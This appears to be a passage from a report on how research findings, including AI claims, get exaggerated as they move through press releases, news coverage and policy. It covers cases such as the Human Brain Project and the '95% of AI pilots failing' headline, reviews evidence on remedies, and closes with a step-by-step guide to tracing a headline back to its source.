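Exaggeration still played a part. AI researchers had presented narrow achievements as steps towards a general intelligence, and Lighthill attacked that connection. Agar quotes the sociologist James Fleck, who listed a "surfeit of publicity" and light teaching duties among the reasons other departments at Edinburgh resented the AI researchers. So the publicity probably did more harm by making colleagues jealous than by misleading officials.

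### The Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, who called IBM's cat-scale simulation a hoax, said in a 2009 TED talk that scientists could build a detailed simulation of the human brain within ten years. In January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project, which he led, as one of its two scientific "flagships". The plan was to spend about €1 billion over ten years, roughly half of it from the European Union.

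Journalists who wrote about a billion-euro plan to simulate the brain reported it accurately. The scientists had made that promise directly to officials in a long proposal, which expert reviewers assessed, so it would be hard to argue that a misleading news story won the money. The extravagant promise very probably helped, but the project also offered benefits for medicine and computing, and there is no way to test whether it would have won without promising to simulate the brain.

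In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter about the Human Brain Project, and hundreds more signed later. They objected to the project's narrow approach and to how it was run by its leaders, who had cut much of the research on thinking and behaviour, which angered many of them. A mediation committee largely agreed with them in March 2015. The small group of executives around Henry Markram lost control, and the project turned towards building shared data, software and computing for other neuroscientists.

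The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after spending about €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. Its main legacy is EBRAINS, an online service with brain atlases, data and simulation tools. The researchers also developed computers modelled on nerve cells and published thousands of papers, but they did not simulate a human brain.

Only about €54 million of the EU's money went to the first phase, which ran until March 2016. Almost seven-eighths of the funding therefore came after the protest letter made the criticism public. The Commission kept paying once the aims became more realistic, although the total fell well short of the original €1 billion.

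### "95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing"

Distortion can make a technology look worse as well as better. In August 2025, some people blamed a fall in share prices on a gloomy report, *The GenAI Divide*. In it, Aditya Challapally and colleagues at Project NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology group that works on systems for connecting AI agents, wrote that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. On 18 August, Fortune reported in a headline that 95% of companies' pilots were failing.

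The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses from managers at conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly known AI projects. The 95% comes from the last row of this table.

| Type of tool | Organisations that investigated it | Ran a pilot | Put it into use successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools for a specific business task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

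Most of the organisations in the 95% had never run a pilot, so they couldn't have had one fail. Among those that piloted a task-specific tool, a quarter succeeded (5 out of 20), compared with four in five for general chatbots. These rates are rough, because a company may run several pilots and the sample was not random, but both imply a much lower failure rate than the headline's 95%.

Success also meant that users or executives had noticed a marked or lasting effect on productivity or profit. A company that hadn't measured any effect would count as a failure, so failure didn't necessarily mean a return of zero. The researchers also found that employees at over 90% of the companies regularly used personal chatbots for work. The exaggeration began with Challapally's team, whose summary left out most of this. They also had an interest in the conclusion, since they recommended AI agents that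 learn and remember, similar to the technology their own project was promoting.

On 19 August the Nasdaq index fell about 1.5%, Nvidia fell 3.5% and the software company Palantir fell more than 9%. News reports connected the fall with the 95% figure, and also mentioned that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just said investors were overexcited about AI. A well-known short seller (an investor who profits when a share falls) had been attacking Palantir's valuation that week, and traders were waiting for the head of the US central bank to speak on interest rates. The Nasdaq rose almost 2% on the day of the speech and was at a record high by early September.

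The report may have given nervous investors a reason to sell. But the one-day fall had so many possible explanations that nobody can say how much of it the report caused, and any effect did not last.

### When officials repeat a finding

News can change what people discuss in politics. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2017) describes an experiment in which Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on a chosen policy area at random times. Social media posts about that area rose by 19.4% on the first day. Because the timing was random, this is good evidence that coverage draws attention. However, the researchers measured discussion, and a legislature may not act on a widely discussed subject.

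The clearest case of a distorted brain finding reaching a government is the "Mozart effect". In 1993 Frances Rauscher and colleagues reported in *Nature* that 36 college students did better on spatial reasoning tests for about 15 minutes after listening to ten minutes of a Mozart sonata. As the story spread, it became a claim that Mozart makes babies more intelligent. In January 1998 Georgia's governor, Zell Miller, asked for $105,000 to give every newborn in the state a recording of classical music, and that year Florida passed a law requiring state-funded child-care centres to play it daily. Both policies depended on the distortion, since Rauscher's team had not tested babies. The policies were also very cheap, and no powerful group had a reason to object.

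In May 2025 a US government commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health that misrepresented research in similar ways. The news site NOTUS contacted researchers whose work the commission had cited. One had studied light and sleep hormones in college students, but the commission used the study as evidence about children. Another had compared antidepressants with each other and with a placebo, but the commission cited her review in support of psychotherapy, which the review had not covered. At least seven of the cited papers did not exist. The Washington Post found traces in some references' web addresses suggesting that someone had used ChatGPT to compile them. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and issued a corrected version.

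Yet the commission kept its conclusions after correcting the references. Kennedy had held many of those views for years, and the citations probably supported decisions more than they shaped them. The Lighthill report's influence is hard to judge for the same reason, because the research council seems to have known roughly what conclusion it wanted.

Official documents about AI can also create distortion. In October 2025, staff working for Senator Bernie Sanders on a US Senate committee estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They got this figure by asking ChatGPT how far AI could take over the tasks in official job descriptions. The staff explained their method, and the prediction may turn out to be right. But a news story that cites "a Senate report" and leaves out the method makes the estimate sound like the result of an economic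 study.

Anyone who wants to know whether *Your Brain on ChatGPT* or the fractions study has influenced school rules on AI would have to do the same kind of work as NOTUS. They would need more than a citation in the guidance, such as an earlier draft or a record of officials changing their minds after the headlines appeared.

### Does hype end in a funding winter?

Critics of Eon's virtual fly worried that the company would damage the credibility of the whole field. People who warn of this usually have in mind AI "winters", periods when funding collapsed after researchers had promised too much. The late 1980s fit this description best. Haigh attributes that winter to the bursting of a hype bubble around expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists.

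Machine translation is another fairly good example. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated a few dozen Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words, and its developers suggested that the problem might be largely solved within five years. These promises raised expectations, but American funding continued for another 12 years and largely ended after a committee sponsored by the main government funders reported in 1966 that progress had been poor.

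The supposed AI winter of 1974 to 1980 looks much weaker. Haigh found that membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. People can join without a grant, so this doesn't show that funding grew, and the few elite laboratories may well have lost funding while the wider field expanded. But some of those losses had little to do with broken promises. Haigh points to a 1973 American law that stopped the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military use. Congress passed it because the Vietnam War had heightened concerns about military influence over universities.

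The British cuts did not last either. Agar records that Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed AI for the research council in 1982 and recommended a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh. Nine years earlier, Needham had basically agreed with Lighthill's report in one of the published comments on it.

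## Why does exaggeration persist, and what reduces it?

Scientists, press officers, reporters and companies can all gain from a strong claim, and they seldom face consequences if it turns out to be too strong. Many of them also don't think they are exaggerating. In a randomised trial with British press offices, cautious releases tended to lead to cautious news with no detectable loss of coverage, but the researchers couldn't determine how much the wording of the releases contributed. Nobody seems to have tested most of the other remedies.

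### What each party gains

*Communicating Science* (Schroeder, 2010), an article in an environmental health journal, explained that publicity may bring scientists citations, which can help them win grants and promotion. Scientists get these benefits only if reporters cover the study, so they have a reason to want an attention-getting press release. British universities gained another reason in 2014, when the national research assessment first covered the effects of research on society. In a December 2019 survey by Fast Track Impact and The Conversation, all the researchers and 80% of the press officers thought media engagement was very or extremely important for having such effects. The survey had only 80 replies, probably from people with a particular interest in the subject.

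Excitement, like ambition, can lead researchers to exaggerate. In Science News' *This study of hype in press releases will change journalism*, the journalist Paul Raeburn describes researchers who have worked on a study for ten years and get carried away when the press finally takes notice. A press officer may be unable to restrain them. Matt Shipman says in the same article that most people who write releases have little technical expertise and "rely on researchers to get it right".

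Whether exaggeration persists depends largely on how managers judge their press officers. Mark Henderson, then head of communications at the Wellcome Trust, a large research funder, warned that an office that only counts media hits may give its best score to a "super hyped" release. In Orinoco Comms' *Research comms is not a nice-to-have*, Helen Jamison, who led a 2022 review of the profession for Britain's Science Media Centre, says that marketing staff can show their bosses clicks, but a press officer who has kept a bad story out of the news has nothing to show for it. The same must be true of a press officer who talks a scientist out of an exaggerated headline.

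Jamison's review drew on 41 interviews and a survey of 116 press officers, 83% of whom had in the previous five years considered leaving their jobs. She says in *We want this project to be the start of a discussion* that some universities had shifted effort from media relations to marketing and student recruitment. Fiona Fox, who started the Science Media Centre, writes in *The pandemic was a missed opportunity for science advocacy*, published in Times Higher Education, that the top communications jobs began going to people from marketing or politics. If experienced press officers leave, fewer people remain who can read a paper critically and argue with its author. But neither Jamison nor Fox measured whether press releases got worse.

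Reporters often lack the time to catch an exaggeration. Williams and Clifford (2009), in *Mapping the Field*, surveyed 42 science, health, environment and technology journalists in the British national media. Over half (53%) said their workload had risen a lot in five years, 46% had less time than before to research and check stories, and 22% no longer had enough time to check facts properly. Some felt pressure to run a story only because a competitor might. Others spent much of their time persuading news desks not to run bad science from press releases and news agencies. The survey is old, and it covered specialists, who can probably spot a weak study more easily than general reporters.

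A company can profit from an announcement that no newspaper covers, because customers and investors may read it directly. Nobody seems to have interviewed the people who write AI companies' announcements, so we can only infer their motives from cases such as Eon's virtual fly. Companies have some reason for restraint when they sell what they announce, because customers will find out whether the product works. The fly wasn't for sale, so no customer could test whether it was a real upload.

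### Why exaggerate for so little coverage?

Exaggerated releases get little or no extra coverage, but a press officer would have trouble noticing this. One who writes that a food "boosts memory" and gets three news stories never learns how many stories "is linked to better memory" would have got. Press officers can therefore go on believing for years, without any evidence, that strong wording works.

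Many press officers also have a different idea of what exaggeration is. Samuel, Williams and Gardner interviewed ten of them in 2012 for *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* (2015). All ten felt obliged to produce honest releases, and none thought press officers like themselves were the source of hype. They considered a release responsible if its facts were correct, it included caveats, even in the last paragraph, and it put the more speculative statements in quotation marks. Tone hardly mattered to them, and one said that being sensationalist and being accurate "shouldn't be mutually exclusive".

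The researchers showed the press officers a Daily Mirror article about using brain scans to communicate with severely brain-injured patients. Most thought it was fine, although one objected that it left out how few patients the method had worked for. In separate interviews, some relatives of brain-injured people found the same article too optimistic. One said it made you think you were going to speak to the patient "through this magic machine". A press officer who had once been a doctoral student in neuroscience said the article would have seemed "hideous" back then, but no longer did.

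Ten interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but they fit the Cardiff team's impression that most exaggeration is unintentional. Samuel and her colleagues conclude that asking press officers to reflect more on hype is unlikely to achieve much. That seems right for general appeals, because press officers who already consider their releases accurate will assume the appeal is meant for someone else. A specific rule, such as never writing "causes" about an observational study, is harder to misunderstand.

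Samuel and colleagues describe press releases as a way for researchers to persuade possible funders that their work deserves money. A strong claim could therefore be worth making even if no newspaper reported it, though nobody seems to have measured how often such claims help win funding.

### The trial with nine press offices

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested whether changing the wording of press releases changes the news. Nine British press offices at universities, journals and funders sent the researchers their health releases just before issuing them. The researchers randomly assigned each of 312 releases to one of four groups.

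| Group | Releases | What the researchers suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 89 | An irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage" |
| Matched claims | 64 | A headline and main claim that suit the type of study |
| Statement about cause | 79 | A sentence on whether the study can show cause and effect |
| Both | 80 | Both of the real changes |

For an observational study, a claim that matches the evidence would be that wine "may increase" cancer risk or "is associated with" it. For an experiment, it would be that wine "increases" or "can increase" the risk, so the researchers sometimes suggested stronger wording. A typical statement about cause was that "this was an observational study" and could not show that wine had caused the extra cancers.

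The press offices could accept, edit or reject each suggestion. Of the 144 releases in the two groups that were meant to get matched claims, 55 already had them and 30 made no causal claim. The researchers suggested a new main claim for the other 59, and the offices adopted 35. The offices accepted a similar share of suggestions to add a statement about cause, 66 of 111, but only 9 of 22 suggested headlines.

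Two people who didn't know which group a release was in then coded the 2,257 resulting news stories. The team ran an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares the groups as randomly assigned, whatever wording the offices finally used. They also ran an as-treated analysis, which compares releases by their final wording, regardless of group. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for releases with the change and the second for those without it. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

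| Outcome | Intention-to-treat | As-treated |
|---|---|---|
| News headline matches the evidence | 56% and 52%* | 60% and 32%* |
| Main claim in the news matches the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39%* |
| News includes a statement about cause | 15% and 10% | 20% and under 1%* |
| Release with matched claims gets coverage | 55% and 55% | 58% and 60%, or the reverse |
| Release with a statement about cause gets coverage | 53% and 56% | 66% and 52%* |

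(The paper's abstract and results section give the 58% and 60% in opposite orders.)

The two analyses differ so much because the randomised groups ended up with similar releases. Among releases about observational studies, 91% of main claims were suitably cautious in the groups that received suggestions, compared with 82% in the other groups. If the release's wording caused the whole gap of 28 percentage points in the as-treated column (67% versus 39%), this 9-point difference between the groups' releases would change the news by only about 2.5 points (0.28 × 9). The intention-to-treat analysis found a difference of 2 points, which is roughly what a large effect of wording would produce in this trial, but chance could easily produce it too.

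The as-treated comparison is not randomised, so, as in the earlier counts, a careful scientist may influence both the release and the news. The researchers acknowledge this but point out that releases have a known way to affect the news, because journalists read them.

The only significant intention-to-treat result was for headlines, and it deserves little weight. It came entirely from the group that received both changes, where 62% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% in the control group and 49% in the group that received matched claims alone. Since the press offices had changed so few headlines, the result could plausibly be due to chance.

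The result for causal statements is more convincing. Reporters almost never included one unless the press release did, so they very probably took them from the releases. Even when a release included one, four out of five stories left it out.

The trial found no evidence that caution reduces coverage, though it can't rule out a modest reduction. For matched claims, the intention-to-treat interval includes a fall in coverage from 55% to about 46%, and the trial changed so few releases that it could have missed a real loss as easily as a real benefit. The as-treated comparison is more useful here because it reflects what reporters saw, and it shows no loss either. Releases with a statement about cause even got more coverage. Adams and colleagues suggest that the statements may have made the releases more credible, but press officers may also have taken more care over studies they expected to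 do well.

In an interview for the British Neuroscience Association's *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Chris Chambers, one of the trial's leaders, carefully described the main finding as an association between accurate releases and accurate news. But the summary box above the interview reads "More accurate university press releases = more accurate news".

### Did a paper about exaggeration reduce it?

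The large share of cautious drafts in the trial may have been part of a wider change. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton and his colleagues compared press releases from the first half of 2014 with those from the first half of 2015. The original Cardiff study of exaggeration had appeared in the BMJ between the two periods, in December 2014. The team used releases from the same 20 universities and from the BMJ, removed the dates so that coders couldn't tell the years apart, and kept only the 98 releases about observational studies whose papers had not already overstated causation.

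The share of releases that overstated it fell from 28% (16% to 45%) to 13% (6% to 25%). The BMJ paper could well have had an effect, because the press officers involved were among the people most likely to have heard of it, and the Cardiff team had discussed it with some of them while preparing the trial.

But the fall only just reached statistical significance, and there was no comparison group of press offices that hadn't heard of the paper. Staff may have changed, and other critics were also scrutinising health news. 2014 may also have been an unusually bad year. A similar measure had given 19% for 2011, so the rate may have risen and then fallen regardless of the paper. Bratton's team mention all of these possibilities.

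Overstatement in the news fell from 30% to 20%, which could be due to chance. The drop is about what one would expect if reporters kept copying releases as before, because some news stories overstate a cause even when the release doesn't. The team also found that about 40% of the 168 observational papers it examined already made causal claims.

The nine offices in the trial also began to include caveats about cause more often. Fewer than 10% of their releases about observational studies in 2014 and 2015 had an explicit one, compared with over 30% of the drafts they later sent to the researchers. These offices may not be typical, because they had volunteered for a trial about accuracy and knew someone would read their drafts. Still, they show that press officers can routinely include such caveats.

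### Names, labels and outside experts

*Preventing bad reporting on health research* (Goldacre, 2014), an editorial published with the BMJ study, proposed treating press releases as part of the scientific record. Each release would name the press officers and scientists responsible for it. The paper would link to the release so that other scientists could see both, and journals would publish letters correcting releases, as they already do for papers. Goldacre thought scientists would be more careful if their reputations were at stake. He wrote that guidelines for good practice already existed but people "routinely ignored" them.

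Nobody seems to have tested these proposals. Naming authors would have helped in the dispute over Berkeley's release about the fractions study, since readers could have seen whether Rachit Dubey had approved it. Links would make it easier to compare a release with its paper. The threat to reputations is less certain to work, because colleagues who see nothing wrong with a release won't think less of its author.

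Goldacre also suggested, "mischievously" by his own account, that a student could use the Cardiff team's public data to name the worst offenders. One reader replied on the journal's website with a basic analysis of the data. Another objected that the academic system encourages exaggeration, so blaming individuals would miss part of the problem. Goldacre and the second reader could both be right, since a public ranking would change what the system rewards.

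Labels have been easier to introduce. Since 2018, Britain's Science Media Centre has asked press officers to put three labels on medical releases: whether the research is peer-reviewed, what type of study it is, and whether it involved people, animals or cells. The centre's guidance, *AMS press release labelling system for new medical research* (2024), also warns against causal language when the type of study can't support it.

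In *the labelling system for medical research press releases*, Lethbridge reports a survey of 29 press officers who used the labels. Most thought they made little or no difference. Five said the labels had changed or might have changed their language, ten said the same about including caveats, and two had decided against issuing a release. One described looking at the labels on a draft and softening "causes" in the headline because the study was observational. These are the officers' impressions of their own work, and counting "might have" answers may overstate the labels' effect. On its website, the BMJ describes a test of the labels with Cardiff University as "positive" but gives no figures.

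A correctly labelled release can still mislead. HealthNewsReview (2020) cites a University of Reading release about modified dairy products that "benefit" the heart. Its labels accurately describe a peer-reviewed, randomised trial in people, but the text doesn't give the size of the difference in cholesterol or warn that it might be too small to matter. Earle Holland, a retired university press officer, told the site that labels falsely suggest better quality. The Science Media Centre itself warns that a label doesn't mean the study or the release is good.

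The medical labels would be of little use for most AI research, but press officers could adapt the idea. Readers would have learned something important about Eon's fly from a short label such as "company's own test, no paper" or "demonstration video".

The evidence for quoting independent experts is somewhat better. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019) combined the British sample from 2011 with a Dutch one from 2015. Of the stories that quoted an outside expert, 13% exaggerated a causal claim, compared with 28% of the others. Other new quotations, which mostly came from the researchers whose work was being reported, made no difference. But only 46 stories quoted an outside expert, and 6 of those exaggerated, so two or three more exaggerated stories would have changed the result considerably. The quotes may also not be what reduced exaggeration,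 since a reporter who has time to call an outside expert probably also has time to read the paper.

Science media centres collect outside comment before the embargo ends to make it easier for journalists to get. In a 2018 survey by New Zealand's Science Media Centre, 98% of media professionals called the centre useful and 89% thought it affected science coverage. These answers are evidence that users were satisfied, but not that stories became more accurate. Outside experts can also be wrong or have interests of their own. Bossema's team cite an earlier study in which a quarter of the commentators lacked relevant expertise and more than half had an academic conflict of interest.

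### Explaining what a study doesn't show

Scientists can try to prevent misreadings. Chambers recommends a section in the release headed "What this study does NOT show", but told the British Neuroscience Association that there was no evidence yet that it works. The trial's result for statements about cause is the closest thing to a test, and it suggests that some reporters would use such a section and most would not. Timing probably matters too, because the questions and answers about *Your Brain on ChatGPT* were little use to a reporter who had already filed a story.

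Publishing the methods or a checkable proof with an announcement lets outsiders detect exaggeration sooner, as they did with the Riemann proof, but doesn't prevent it. Even complete evidence helps readers only if reporters use it, and a proof checker can't determine whether a result is new or important.

### How to trace a headline to its source

Fifteen minutes is often enough for a reader to find out where an exaggeration began. One example is the headline "AI can now read your mind with 90% accuracy", which is invented, as is everything below about the study behind it.

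1. Write down what the headline claims. Here, an AI system can tell what anyone is thinking, and it is right nine times out of ten.
2. Find the earliest version. Follow the story's links, or search for an unusual phrase or number and compare dates. The story credits a technology site, which links to a university press release. Ten other stories repeat the technology site's misspelling of the lead scientist's name, so they don't count as ten separate confirmations.
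3. Compare the headline with the release. The release is titled "AI decodes what people see from brain scans". The technology site turned seeing into thinking, and "your" was also its addition.
4. Open the paper and look for the number, what the researchers tested and what they compared it with. Seven volunteers each spent ten hours in a scanner while the system learned their individual patterns. It then had to choose which of two pictures a volunteer was looking at. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and the system was right 90% of the time. The release left out the two pictures and the ten hours, so part of the exaggeration began at the university. If there is no paper, look for a technical report or test data, and treat the claim as the announcer's own account until someone else has checked it.
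5. Look for anything newer, including corrections, comments from outside experts and attempts to repeat the work. A second team has since reported 88% with 30 volunteers. The finding is therefore more solid than the first paper alone could show, and dismissing it as hype would also be a mistake.
6. Rewrite the headline so that it fits the evidence: "AI can tell from a brain scan which of two pictures a person is looking at, after hours of training on that person".
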